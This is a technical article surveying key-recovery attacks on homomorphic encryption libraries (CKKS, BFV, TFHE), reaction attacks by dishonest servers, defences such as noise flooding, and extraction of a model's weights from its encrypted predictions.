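The failures came at extreme settings, where the numbers were so large that rounding errors in the computer's own arithmetic made the last digits inaccurate. More accurate decryption therefore made the attack more reliable. RNS-HEAAN, a variant of HEAAN, lost a few bits of precision when converting between two number formats, and Li and Micciancio recovered keys from it much more often after they corrected this.

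In these tests the attacker saw every number the ciphertext held, up to 32,768. A client that shares one score out of thousands reveals less, but the tests did not measure how much less.

The libraries implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS does have the IND-CPA security that its designers claimed. But IND-CPA security only covers attackers who never see decrypted results.

### IND-CPA-D

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger security notion, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees some decryptions. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and a challenger encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. The attacker can have any computation run on the resulting ciphertexts, and can ask for the decrypted result if the computation should give the same answer for the left and right messages. The attacker then guesses whether the left or right messages were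 encrypted.

For example, the attacker could submit the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) and ask for the sum. The correct sum is 3 either way, so the rules allow the attacker to see it. With an exact scheme it sees 3, which it already knew, but with CKKS it might see 2.96 and use that to find the key. It can then decrypt everything and win the game.

Without the rule about equal answers, the attacker could win just by reading the result. The game also requires every ciphertext to come from honest encryption and honest computation, so it doesn't cover a server that makes up its own ciphertexts, as in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026).

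An application that limits how many results it shares under each key may still be insecure. With CKKS, a single shared result can be enough for an attack. Li and Micciancio also proved that for every number k, there are approximate schemes that remain secure after k shared results and fail completely after one more, so surviving many shared results doesn't guarantee that the next one is safe.

### How results reach the server

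The PALISADE developers responded to the attack in *Making CKKS More Secure*, a statement now on the site of the library's successor, OpenFHE. They write that IND-CPA may be too weak for "some special practical applications", but such applications are not hard to find.

Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that encrypt their patient records under one public key and upload them to a cloud service. A researcher asks for a statistic, the service computes it under encryption, and someone with the secret key decrypts the answer for the researcher. The service may check that the statistic reveals nothing about any individual patient. But a researcher who also obtains the ciphertext may be able to use it with the answer to find the key and decrypt every hospital's records.

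*On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, by Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, gives another example. In federated training, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, and a server adds up their encrypted contributions. If the organisations later publish the finished model, the server has both the ciphertexts of the model's parameters and their decrypted values.

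A single user of an encrypted prediction service could make the same mistake. A doctor might copy a risk score into a patient record stored by the same cloud company, or an app might include the score in an error report. A customer who gets a strange result might send it to the company's support staff. These are ordinary things to do with a prediction, and the software may not warn the user that the last few digits are sensitive.

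How much a shared result reveals depends on what the client does with the number before sharing it. If a doctor writes "high risk" instead of the score, most of the noise disappears. A chatbot's client also turns the decrypted numbers into words, so publishing the answer reveals far less than publishing the numbers.

### Adding noise before release

The natural fix is for the client to hide the noise that decryption leaves in the answer. One way, called noise flooding, is to add fresh random noise to every result before sharing it. In the toy example, the client could add 6 to the 74 and share 80 ÷ 25, or 3.2. A server that didn't account for the added noise would calculate the key as 79 instead of 7. But the answer is now further from the correct value of 3.

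Li and Micciancio pointed out that an attacker might get the same ciphertext decrypted many times and average the results, which would gradually remove the fresh noise. The client can prevent this by computing the noise from the ciphertext and a secret, so that the same ciphertext always gives the same answer. Li and Micciancio also suggested rounding off enough digits to make the decryption exact.

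*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) showed how to turn an approximate scheme that is only IND-CPA secure into one that meets the stronger notion. The method uses differential privacy to limit how much a ciphertext's own error can affect the released answer. Apple uses the same mathematics to limit how much one person's queries can affect what a server sees. According to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024), the method's security proof for CKKS requires Gaussian noise of sufficiently high variance.

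Adding noise makes the decrypted result less precise. Suppose the result is accurate to 30 bits, or about nine decimal digits. If the client adds noise about a thousand times as large as the existing error, the result loses 10 bits of accuracy, leaving about six digits. Many classifiers would still pick the same category, because the top score usually leads by more than the added noise. The loss of precision may matter more when the result feeds into further calculations.

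A developer can restore the lost digits by computing with more precision, but this requires a larger modulus, which often makes ciphertexts longer and slower to process.

In 2024 Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues reported in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that OpenFHE, HElib and HEAAN had responded to the 2021 attack by adding Gaussian noise to decryption, while Lattigo, another open-source library, rounded the results. SEAL instead advised users not to share decrypted CKKS results. That advice doesn't reduce precision, but it only works if the developer reads it and the user's behaviour can be controlled.

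Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, asked which applications the attack affects. A client that does not share its decrypted results gains nothing from the added noise and loses precision. The software could therefore ask whether the client will share a result, and add noise only if so.

### Average noise and worst-case noise

A library decides how much noise to add by estimating how large the error in a result could be. OpenFHE was the first major library to claim to use the 2022 repair, but it estimated the error for typical computations instead of the worst ones. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered a secret key from OpenFHE using a single shared result.

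The gap between the two kinds of estimate can be large. If a server adds 10,000 ciphertexts with independent errors, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The total error grows with the square root of the number of ciphertexts, so it is typically about 100 times as large as a single error. If the server instead adds the same ciphertext 10,000 times, nothing cancels and the total error is 10,000 times as large as a single error, so noise chosen to hide the typical total is 100 times too small.

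A library has good reason to use the smaller estimate, because assuming independent errors is reasonable for many computations, and planning for the worst case burdens every user to guard against something that rarely happens. But the attacker in the IND-CPA-D game chooses both the messages and the computation, so it can deliberately choose an unusual case.

HElib let developers estimate the error by running the computation on sample data and measuring the result. Guo and colleagues argue that this is unsafe too, because it works only if the real data and computation resemble those used in the test. Making the added noise depend on the ciphertext stops an attacker from averaging repeated decryptions of one ciphertext, but they also found a way around this measure and conclude that it adds no real protection.

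### Rare errors in exact schemes

Li and Micciancio had proved that exact schemes do not have this problem. If decryption always returns the correct answer, an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can already calculate that answer, so seeing it reveals nothing new. For a few years, most researchers thought that only CKKS needed the stronger notion of security.

The proof, however, requires the probability of a wrong answer to be negligible. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (2024), Cheon, Choe and colleagues pointed out that nearly all fast implementations have a higher error probability than that. Developers accept this for speed, and Zama explains in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that allowing a small chance of a wrong answer can significantly reduce computation and memory.

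In the earlier toy example, an error of −13 made the client read 2 instead of 3. If the client shares the 2 with someone who knows that the correct answer is 3, that person learns that the error was unusually large, exceeding the limit of 12.5 in size. A correct answer would have revealed almost nothing about the error, whose size depends partly on the secret key.

Even one failure can break IND-CPA-D. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a ciphertext holds 0 or 1. The attacker multiplies it by an encryption of 0 and asks for the decrypted result, which the rules allow because the answer should be 0 either way. But if the encryption of 0 is faulty and behaves like a 1, the result is the hidden bit.

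Cheon and colleagues proved that the extra advantage an attacker gains from seeing decrypted results is at most the failure probability multiplied by the number of results seen. Their simple attack comes close to this limit. With a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a million shared results, for example, the advantage is about one in a million. Cryptographers usually want it to be far smaller, and sharing more results would increase it.

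The probability of a wrong answer, previously a matter of reliability, thus became part of the scheme's security. Users might not complain about one wrong answer in a trillion, but an attacker who can request a trillion answers may learn something from the wrong one.

### From wrong answers to the secret key

Cheon and colleagues used decryption failures to recover whole keys. They first attacked BFV in OpenFHE, with 4,096 coefficients and a 60-bit modulus. They added a ciphertext to itself repeatedly, so that its errors built up in one direction. The error grew large enough to show up in the decrypted message, and they could calculate the key from it. Under an estimate that treats errors as independent, the chance of a wrong answer was only about one in 2 to the power of 190 million.

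The argument for TFHE is different. Before bootstrapping, the server rounds every number in the ciphertext to a coarser scale. Anyone can see how much each number changed, but the effect on the result depends on which bits of the secret key are 1. When bootstrapping fails, the rounding errors at the positions of those bits were probably large and in the same direction. Because one failure reveals little about any single bit, an attacker needs many failures to see a pattern.

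Cheon and colleagues tested this on TFHE-rs, Zama's open-source library, for which Zama gave a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ per operation. At around 10 milliseconds for each operation, they would have had to run one processor thread for over 300 years to expect a single failure. They therefore tried two substitutes:

- They changed the parameters so that about 1% of the operations failed, while keeping 128-bit security in the ordinary IND-CPA sense. After a million attempts, they had correctly recovered 597 of the key's 600 bits.
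- They kept the default parameters but simulated the failures. In the simulation, 256 failures were enough to recover the entire key.

The simulation shows that failures reveal the key, but collecting 256 of them at the default setting, where one operation in 2⁴⁰ fails, would take about 90,000 years on one thread, or a year on 90,000 threads. The client would also have to decrypt and share a vast number of results. Cheon and colleagues estimate that specialised hardware would cut the wait for one failure from 300 years to about one.

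Other settings leave much less margin. Cheon and colleagues report these failure probabilities:

| Software | Failure probability | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Zama's compiler for TFHE-rs | About 2⁻¹⁷ | 130,000 |
| TFHE-rs, default parameters in the version tested | At most 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 trillion |
| OpenFHE's version of TFHE, depending on the settings | 2⁻³³ to 2⁻¹⁰¹ | 9 billion to 3 × 10³⁰ |

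These figures come from 2023 and 2024 versions, and developers can lower them by choosing other parameters.

Checri and colleagues independently attacked a wider range of libraries. Their method also increases the errors in selected ciphertexts until decryption starts to give wrong results. The point at which this happens reveals how large the original error was, and with enough known errors they can solve for the key. They ran the complete attack on a laptop.

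| Library and scheme | Estimated IND-CPA security | Decrypted results used | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 227 bits | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| SEAL, BGV | 227 bits | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 bits | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 256 bits | 3,475,514 | 68 min 50 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 217 bits | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 bits | 146,072 | 0.2 s |

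The high security levels gave no protection, because they measure how hard it is to find the key without seeing any decrypted results. TFHElib, an early TFHE library, was the fastest to break because its keys are shorter. It also lets users add ciphertexts without bootstrapping, so the errors can build up.

The main practical obstacle is the number of decrypted results the attacker needs. No doctor will send a cloud company 600,000 predictions on request, but an automated service that decrypts answers for anyone with an account might send that many within a day, especially if the requests don't look suspicious. The 2021 attack on CKKS is a much greater danger to an individual user, because one or a few results can be enough and the attacker doesn't have to choose the computation.

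HElib was the only library that withstood the attack by Checri and colleagues. It keeps a running upper bound on the error in each ciphertext and does not decrypt a ciphertext whose error may be too large, so the attacker never sees the wrong answers. Checri and colleagues did not rule out that an attacker could still narrow down the possible errors and so weaken the key somewhat.

### Why threshold schemes are more exposed

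With most encrypted services, the client can avoid these attacks by keeping its results private. That is rarely possible with threshold decryption, because the parties that share the key normally see the results they decrypt together. Any of them could try to recover the full key from those results, and a party that succeeded could then decrypt without the others.

Each party therefore has to add noise to its part of the decryption. Designers of threshold schemes already included this noise because their security proofs required it, but nobody had shown a concrete attack that it prevented. Checri and colleagues demonstrated one against Lattigo's threshold version of BFV with five parties. With the small amount of noise that Lattigo 5 added by default, they recovered the joint key in 18 minutes and 20 seconds. Their attack had taken 6 minutes and 40 seconds with the same parameters but without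 threshold decryption.

Some of Lattigo's examples suggest far more noise, with a standard deviation of 2³⁰. Checri and colleagues found that this would slow the attack but not stop it. The attacker could look for ciphertexts with an error of exactly zero, which would require examining about 50 times as many.

The security proof requires the added noise to grow with both the error already in the ciphertext and the desired security level. For 128-bit security, the noise's standard deviation must be 2⁶⁴ times that of the existing error. Exact schemes can still decrypt correctly if the parameters leave enough space between neighbouring messages, because rounding removes both the added noise and the existing error.

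CKKS has no such rounding step. Noise of this size would destroy about 64 bits of precision, or 19 decimal digits, and Checri and colleagues conclude that it would make results on 64-bit data useless. This is a serious obstacle to having a committee jointly hold the key for a CKKS chatbot such as Bel-0, unless the committee members never see the raw numbers or the designers find a proof that needs less noise.

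Cheon and colleagues also examined Noah's Ark, a threshold version of TFHE. For its four published parameter sets, they calculated that the probability of a decryption failure was at least 2⁻⁷³, 2⁻⁸⁵, 2⁻¹¹¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴⁶⁰. If the true probability were 2⁻⁷³, the highest of these, about one decryption in 10²² would fail, too few for an attacker to realistically collect enough failures. But these figures are lower limits based on one source of error, and Cheon and colleagues say the true probabilities might be significantly higher.

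### The price of making errors rarer

Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that developers can prevent the 2024 attacks on exact schemes by making the failure probability of bootstrapping negligible. The client then sees no wrong answers from which an attacker could learn.

Checri and colleagues found that under TFHE, reducing the failure probability from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ increased the time for one bootstrapping from 40 to 60 milliseconds. For BFV, they calculated the parameters needed to combine HElib's approach of blocking doubtful results with a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. For a computation with four multiplications in a row, the modulus grew from 240 to 289 bits and each multiplication took about 35% longer.

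The increase is sometimes greater. With nine multiplications in a row, the larger modulus also required twice as many coefficients, and each multiplication took almost four times as long. Encrypted machine learning is already slow, so developers would rather not impose such a large slowdown on users who never share a result.

### Security for a declared computation

By 2024 researchers disagreed about how to meet IND-CPA-D in practice, according to the abstract of *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a talk that year at Black Alps, a Swiss security conference.

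Alexandru and colleagues argue that the original definition is too strict because it lets the attacker choose any computation the scheme supports, so a library would have to prepare for computations that no real application runs. They propose an application-aware model instead. The developer first declares which computations the application will perform and what range of inputs it will accept. The library then chooses parameters for those computations and inputs, and the security guarantee covers only those.

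Within the declared class, the library can ensure that an exact scheme practically never returns a wrong answer, or that a CKKS client adds enough noise to hide the error. Alexandru and colleagues prove that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are then equivalent, so an IND-CPA-secure scheme is also safe when clients share decrypted results.

Alexandru and colleagues consider the 2024 attacks to be misuse of the libraries. In their account, Guo and colleagues configured OpenFHE for adding n different ciphertexts and then added the same ciphertext n times. The two computations give the same answer when all the inputs are equal, but Alexandru and colleagues count them as different because the errors grow differently. They make a similar complaint about the attack on BFV by Cheon and colleagues, which bypassed OpenFHE's normal parameter selection and used a more aggressive set.

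They also point out that worst-case estimates alone would not satisfy the original definition. Even if a library's estimate covers the worst inputs to one computation, an attacker can choose another computation with a larger error.

Alexandru and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since they work at Duality Technologies and several of them helped develop OpenFHE. But one of them, Daniele Micciancio, helped discover the 2021 attack and proposed IND-CPA-D, so they are not simply defending the old definition.

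Guo and colleagues see the choice of inputs and computation as part of the attack. The IND-CPA-D game lets the attacker make these choices, so a defence that works only for expected choices does not meet the definition. The disagreement is more about who should prevent the attack than about what happened in the experiments.

The application-aware security model is well suited to a service that runs one fixed machine learning model. The developer knows the whole computation in advance and only has to describe it correctly, because an honest-but-curious server will run it as agreed. If outsiders can choose the computation or supply some of the inputs, as in the hospital example, someone also has to ensure that the computation and inputs match the description.

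An attacker learns nothing until the holder of the secret key decrypts and shares a result, so the key holder is the obvious person to check the computation. But the ciphertext alone does not show which computation produced it. To verify that, the key holder would have to obtain the original encrypted inputs, check the work, and confirm that inputs declared as independent are not copies of one another. HElib's running estimate of the error helps only if the server reports it honestly.

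Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge that libraries alone cannot prevent every misuse. They suggest tools that compare a computation with its declaration and warn the developer if the two do not match.

Even a careful developer could get the declaration wrong. A reply in *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, a thread on OpenFHE's forum, explains that the library's setting for the number of additions assumed independent inputs. A program that doubles a ciphertext ten times performs ten additions, but the developer would have had to declare 1,024. The reply also says that OpenFHE did not yet support sufficiently detailed descriptions of a computation. This weakens the charge of misuse, because declaring ten additions would have been natural but unsafe.

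### When the attacker chooses the randomness

The original IND-CPA-D game is also limited because the attacker chooses the messages but the other side encrypts them with fresh random numbers. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt, so an attacker can pick the random numbers too. It could keep trying numbers until some produced unusually large errors, which would make wrong answers more common than the library's stated failure probability suggests.

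Cryptographers have therefore defined a stricter notion, sIND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can also choose the randomness used for encryption. Smart and Walter's deterministic version of TFHE is designed to meet it. A failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ for honestly generated ciphertexts is not enough to meet this notion, because the designer must also show that no choice of randomness makes failures much more likely.

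## A dishonest server that watches the client's reaction: the CKKS attack of October 2026

A client that never shares its decrypted results can still reveal its secret key to the server if the server can see whether the client accepts them. In October 2026, Bian and colleagues published an attack of this kind, called a reaction attack, on CKKS. A dishonest server learns one bit from each ciphertext it returns, based on whether the client accepts the result. With enough of these bits, the server can work out the whole key.

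### What the server has and what it sees

The client generates its keys honestly, keeps the secret key, and gives the server a public encryption key and a set of rotation keys. The server may return any ciphertext. It never receives a decrypted number, and it doesn't measure the timing or power use of the client's device.

A CKKS ciphertext holds a polynomial, and the numbers that a program works with are packed into that polynomial in a different form from its coefficients. The attack needs rotation keys that let the server convert between the two forms. Bootstrapping in CKKS normally relies on this conversion, so clients of systems that bootstrap, such as Themis, usually have to supply suitable keys. Some methods for multiplying encrypted matrices use only two or three rotation keys, but Bian and colleagues say even these can be enough, because the server can combine rotations. The attack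 may not work against a simple application whose keys support only one fixed calculation.

The attack also depends on how the client behaves. It works only if all of these are true:

1. The client decrypts ciphertexts that the server supplies.
2. The client checks whether the decrypted numbers are acceptable, for example whether they fall within an expected range.
3. The outcome affects something the server can observe, such as a retry, an error message or the next step of the protocol.

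### How single bits add up to a key

A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 possible settings. Someone who can test only complete combinations may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough, because the wheels can be solved one at a time.

A CKKS key with 4,096 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, has 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, so a server could not feasibly find it by guessing whole keys. Bian and colleagues found a way to test each coefficient separately. The server returns a ciphertext that passes the client's check only if the coefficient is 0. If the check fails, the server uses a second ciphertext to determine whether the coefficient is 1 or −1.

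For example, if the key were (0, 1, −1, 0, 1, 1), the server would need six responses to find the zeros and four more to find the signs, or ten in total, although there are 729 possible keys of this length. In general, it needs one response for each coefficient and another for each nonzero one, so it needs at most two per coefficient.

The client checks only the size of the decrypted numbers, but that size can depend on the secret key, because decryption always combines the ciphertext with the key. The key's contribution cancels out in an honest ciphertext, leaving the message, but it may not cancel in one that the server has made up.

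The server doesn't have to repeat a query. In the experiments, the client accepted numbers with absolute value up to 1, and the number being tested came out either close to 0 or at about 4 or more. The noise was far too small to turn one result into the other.

### The experiment

Bian and colleagues ran the complete attack on version 6.2.0 of the Lattigo library, using four parameter sets based on the library's standard ones and a fifth for higher precision. They recovered the full key in all 160 runs. None of the more than three million validity responses led them to a wrong conclusion about a coefficient.

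| Coefficients in the key | Runs | Average responses used | Theoretical minimum | Time on one processor thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 | 6,832 | 6,492 | 30 s |
| 4,096, slightly higher precision | 50 | 6,826 | 6,492 | 30 s |
| 16,384 | 50 | 27,313 | 25,968 | 8 min 26 s |
| 65,536 | 5 | 109,232 | 103,872 | 2 h 22 min |
| 65,536, high precision | 5 | 109,219 | 103,872 | 19 h, with five runs at once |

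The times are for a simulated client that ran on the same computer and answered immediately. Against a real client, the server would have to wait for each new request.

The two smallest settings are useful mainly for counting responses. Their modulus of at least 285 bits is far above the published limit for 128-bit security, so an attacker might not need the client's help. The settings with 16,384 and 65,536 coefficients meet the 128-bit standard.

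The server needs far fewer responses to recover a sparse key, which is mostly zeros, because it can test a large group of coefficients at once. If the client accepts the result, every coefficient in the group is zero. Otherwise, the server divides the group in half and tests each part.

Locating the key's nonzero coefficients took 338 responses when there were 32 out of 4,096. With 128 out of 65,536, it took 1,801, compared with 65,664 for the basic method. The responses reveal only the positions, but the server can then work out the signs from the public key without involving the client. Knowing the positions shrinks the lattice problem that protects the key from 65,536 unknowns to 128, and an ordinary computer solved a problem of that size in about 25 minutes. With 32 unknowns, it took less than half a second.

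Where a system uses a sparse secret only during bootstrapping, the client decrypts with an ordinary key, so the larger counts should apply.

Bian and colleagues also recovered the key in all 515 further runs, which used keys with other proportions of zeros or keys whose coefficients follow a bell curve. The bell-curve keys took the most responses, about 5.4 per coefficient, because each coefficient has more possible values.

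### Why the server can't do much better

The theoretical minimum in the table comes from counting possible outcomes. Each response has two, so the server can distinguish at most 2ᵀ keys from T responses. A key with two coefficients has nine possible values, and three responses can distinguish only eight, so the server needs a fourth to be sure of identifying any key.

A key with N coefficients has 3ᴺ possible values, so the server needs at least N × log₂ 3 responses, or about 1.585 per coefficient. This minimum is the key's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify it. The attack uses about 1.667 responses per coefficient on average, about 5% above the minimum, because two thirds of the coefficients are nonzero and need a second response.

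The entropy limit applies to a server that learns about the secret key only from the client's responses. It doesn't account for the public key, which in principle contains enough information to determine the secret key, although nobody knows how to do so efficiently. The sparse attack uses the public key to find the signs, so in principle it could need fewer responses than the limit. In the tests it used 12% to 23% more.

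### Why stronger encryption does not help

In this attack, the server gets its information from the client, which decrypts whatever ciphertext it receives and then reveals something about the result. The usual security argument rests on the assumption that the client does not react in this way. The attack breaks neither Ring-LWE nor the IND-CPA security of CKKS.

Larger parameters therefore give little protection. Doubling the number of coefficients makes the lattice problem far harder if the modulus stays the same, but it only doubles the number of responses the server needs.

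IND-CPA-D does not cover this case either. Bian and colleagues call the two settings incomparable because each attacker can do something the other cannot. The IND-CPA-D attacker sees decrypted numbers, but only from honestly produced ciphertexts, while the server in a reaction attack can submit any ciphertext but sees only one bit for the whole ciphertext. Some IND-CPA-D attacks on exact schemes also need to know only whether a result was correct, but they learn this separately for every number in the ciphertext.

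A client can therefore be safe in one setting and exposed in the other. If it adds enough noise before sharing its CKKS results, it may satisfy IND-CPA-D and still reveal its key by retrying when a result is out of range. A client that never retries avoids the reaction attack, but can reveal its key by publishing a single unprotected score.

### Earlier reaction attacks

Reaction attacks are older than homomorphic encryption. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use a server's error messages to help decrypt messages protected by RSA, then the most common form of public-key encryption. The following year, Chris Hall, Ian Goldberg and Bruce Schneier described similar attacks on several other systems.

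Zhang, Plantard and Susilo (2012), in *Reaction Attack on Outsourced Computing with Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, applied the idea to Gentry's original scheme and a related integer-based scheme. Gentry's bootstrapping key contains a separate encryption of each bit of the secret key, so a client's reaction to one of these ciphertexts can reveal the bit inside. CKKS does not publish separate encryptions of the key's coefficients, which is one reason the attack did not carry over directly.

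Chillotti, Gama and Goubin (2016), in *Attacking FHE-based applications by software fault injections*, argued that the problem affects homomorphic encryption in general, because the server's ability to compute any function on encrypted data also lets it prepare a revealing test. Their attacks obtain one bit of the key per query. They also pointed out that such attacks become more practical as the technology improves, because faster computation lets the server send more queries in the same time and smaller keys take fewer queries to recover.

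Later work concentrated on the exact schemes. *vr2FHE* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues) recovered keys from TFHE and the closely related FHEW. *Ask and Thou Shall Receive* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to BGV and BFV. Bian and colleagues report that the 2024 attack has to repeat its tests because the answers are uncertain, and that it uses roughly 22 queries per coefficient. Several of the earlier attacks send the client many slightly different versions of one ciphertext, a pattern that could show up in the client's logs. The new CKKS attack avoids this pattern because each ciphertext it sends looks fresh and unrelated to the others.

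Cryptographers had reason to expect that some attack of this kind would work. Walter had observed in *On Side-Channel and CVO Attacks against TFHE and FHEW* (2022) that showing an attacker whether ciphertexts are valid is inherently devastating for any IND-CPA-secure encryption based on learning with errors, as Bian and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to make the attack work under approximate arithmetic, with close to the smallest possible number of responses.

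### Would a machine-learning client react?

Bian and colleagues give the example of a client that receives a classifier's scores, finds one outside the expected range, and repeats the query or gives up. This is plausible because programmers routinely check external data before using it, and encrypted models such as Themis can return nonsense even when the server is honest. Without a check, the client might pass a meaningless number on to a doctor or another program.

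Other researchers describe similar situations. Stehlé, in *CPA-D insecurity of exact FHE schemes*, notes that a client might ask for a computation again if the result is weird. In *vr2FHE*, Chaturvedi and colleagues point to services that charge for each correct computation, which gives a customer who receives a wrong answer a financial reason to report it and demand another. The paper also describes an encrypted database that returns a count along with the matching rows. If the count doesn't match the number of rows, the client assumes some rows were lost and repeats the query.

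*Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) goes further and argues that validity responses are often impossible to avoid, because most applications involve repeated queries. But repeated queries are dangerous only when the result affects whether or when the client sends its next query. A client that sends one encrypted sensor reading every minute, whatever comes back, tells the server nothing.

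In some services the server is supposed to learn something about the result. For example, a mail provider that filters encrypted messages has to know which ones are spam. In *IND-CPAC*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues study a design in which the server can decrypt the output of one agreed function, such as the spam filter, and nothing else. They show that a malicious server can misuse this ability to recover the secret key in exact schemes, without waiting for a client to react.

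Even with a suitable client, collecting enough responses may be difficult. For an ordinary key with 65,536 coefficients, the server would need 109,000 responses under that same key. Someone who asks a CKKS chatbot 50 questions a day would take about six years to supply them, while a company whose software requests 10,000 predictions a day would take 11 days. If the key had only 128 nonzero coefficients, the chatbot user would take 36 days and the company less than five hours.

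The failures would also be easy to notice. About 60% of the attack's ciphertexts fail the client's check with an ordinary key, and a similar share fail with a sparse key. Few people would keep using a chatbot that failed that often, but software that retries automatically might keep going until somebody looked at its error log.

In the basic attack, even the results that pass decrypt to numbers close to zero, which are useless to the client. A simple range check would miss this, but a person reading the scores would probably notice. Bian and colleagues point out that the server could combine its test with an honest answer, so that the client receives roughly the result it expected whenever the test passes.

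The simulated client also reacted with perfect consistency, whereas a person may repeat a question because the connection dropped, or ignore a bad answer. The experiments do not show how well the attack would work with such unreliable signals. They are strong evidence that the attack endangers automated clients with fixed rules, but weaker evidence that it endangers people typing into a chat window.

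Bian and colleagues ran everything on their own machines with their own keys and did not test any service in use. They shared the code with the maintainers of the affected libraries before publishing it.

### What the client can do

The most reliable defence that Bian and colleagues propose is for the client to behave the same way towards the server whether or not it accepts a result. The client can still check the result and warn the user privately. This defence removes the third condition for the attack without requiring changes to the encrypted computation.

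Hiding the client's reaction is hard when the user still needs an answer. If the client may not retry after a failure, the user has to do without one. The client could send every query twice so that a second request reveals nothing, but this doubles the server's work and doesn't help when both results are bad. The software also can't stop a user from typing the question again, complaining to customer support or cancelling the subscription. Bian and colleagues list as an open problem how to design a check that allows legitimate retries without helping an attacker.

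If some reactions are unavoidable, the client can limit how many it gives under each key and watch for an unusual number of failures. Checking for suspicious ciphertexts would not work, because they look like ordinary ones before decryption. Bian and colleagues do not say how low the limit should be. It has to be well below the number of reactions needed to recover the full key, since a server that knows part of the key may be able to find the rest with a lattice attack.

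A strict version would replace the secret key after the first rejected result. The server would then learn only which result was the first to fail. Over 100,000 results, this could make a guess at the old key at most about 100,000 times more likely to succeed, which reduces 128-bit security by about 17 bits. The inconvenience depends on the size of the evaluation keys. With keys as large as Bel-0's, an unreliable server could force the client to make repeated long uploads. In the design that Asi and colleagues describe for photo searches, the client already uses a new key for every query, so the server cannot accumulate the client's responses to different queries under one key.

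Adding noise, the usual remedy when clients share CKKS results, does not work well here. The largest number the client accepts is 1, and a failed test produces a number of size 4. The noise that hides the last digits of a score is tiny compared with that gap. To bring the 4 back within the limit, the client would need noise of at least 3, which would also push many honest results out of range. Bian and colleagues leave open what happens when the noise is large enough to make the responses partly random. They also considered basing CKKS on a different kind of polynomial ring, but found that this would slow it down without stopping the attack.

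Chaturvedi and colleagues designed *vr2FHE*, for TFHE and FHEW, to let the client correct some altered results itself instead of requesting new ones. They argue that when the client does request one, the server learns nothing useful from the request. Correction helps against attacks that slightly alter a correct result, because the client can undo the change, but not if the server sends a ciphertext that never contained the right answer.

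The client could also refuse to decrypt anything without a proof of correct computation. This would block the attack's ciphertexts, but the proofs would require a lot of computation. Viand and colleagues also warn that a server with private model weights may be able to choose weights that cause a failure and still produce a valid proof.

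## When the key holder is the adversary: theft of the server's model

Keeping the secret key with the client protects the user but not the owner of a private model. The owner sends every answer to someone who can decrypt it, and enough answers can reveal the model. Many threat models, including *Cerium*'s, exclude this problem. It hardly matters for Bel-0 or Themis, whose weights are public, but it matters to a laboratory that sells predictions from a model it developed itself, because its business depends on keeping the weights private.

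### Learning the weights from the answers

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes a hospital that buys risk scores from a diagnostic laboratory. The laboratory's model multiplies each of four biomarkers by a secret weight and adds the products to a secret constant. The hospital encrypts a patient's biomarkers under its own key, the laboratory computes the score under encryption, and the hospital decrypts it.

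The model consists of five secret numbers, a constant and four weights, and each score gives the hospital an equation in them. If the hospital submits an invented patient whose biomarkers are all 0 and gets a score of 0.5, the constant is 0.5. If changing the first biomarker to 1 raises the score to 2.5, the first weight is 2. Three more queries reveal the other three weights. Narasimhan ran this attack under CKKS and recovered all five numbers to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³.

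The theft doesn't break the encryption, because IND-CPA security doesn't protect the weights from whoever holds the secret key. In *PINFER*, a set of protocols for private predictions, Joye and Petitcolas (2019) call this kind of leakage unavoidable. They require only that the client learn nothing about the model beyond what the answers reveal.

Encryption also makes the theft harder to notice. A laboratory that could read its queries might be suspicious of a patient record with four zeros. If the queries are encrypted, it can't tell this record from a real patient's, although it can still count how many queries each client sends.

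Neural networks are harder to copy because they have more weights and are not simple sums. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares the task to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the inputs, but neural networks are designed for accuracy.

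The attack by Carlini and colleagues works on networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until one of its neurons switches on or off. The change in slope at that point reveals the neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor. With about 3 million queries, they copied a digit recogniser with 100,000 parameters in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million.

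This result doesn't carry over directly to every encrypted service. The attack needs very precise outputs, and CKKS systems usually replace ReLU with a smooth polynomial. Encrypted inference is also slow. The small fraud detector that Kun described takes 2 seconds per query, and at that speed 3 million queries sent one at a time would take 69 days. But some encrypted programs process many inputs packed into one ciphertext, so a model owner who relies on a query limit has to count inputs rather than ciphertexts.

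### Making the answers less informative

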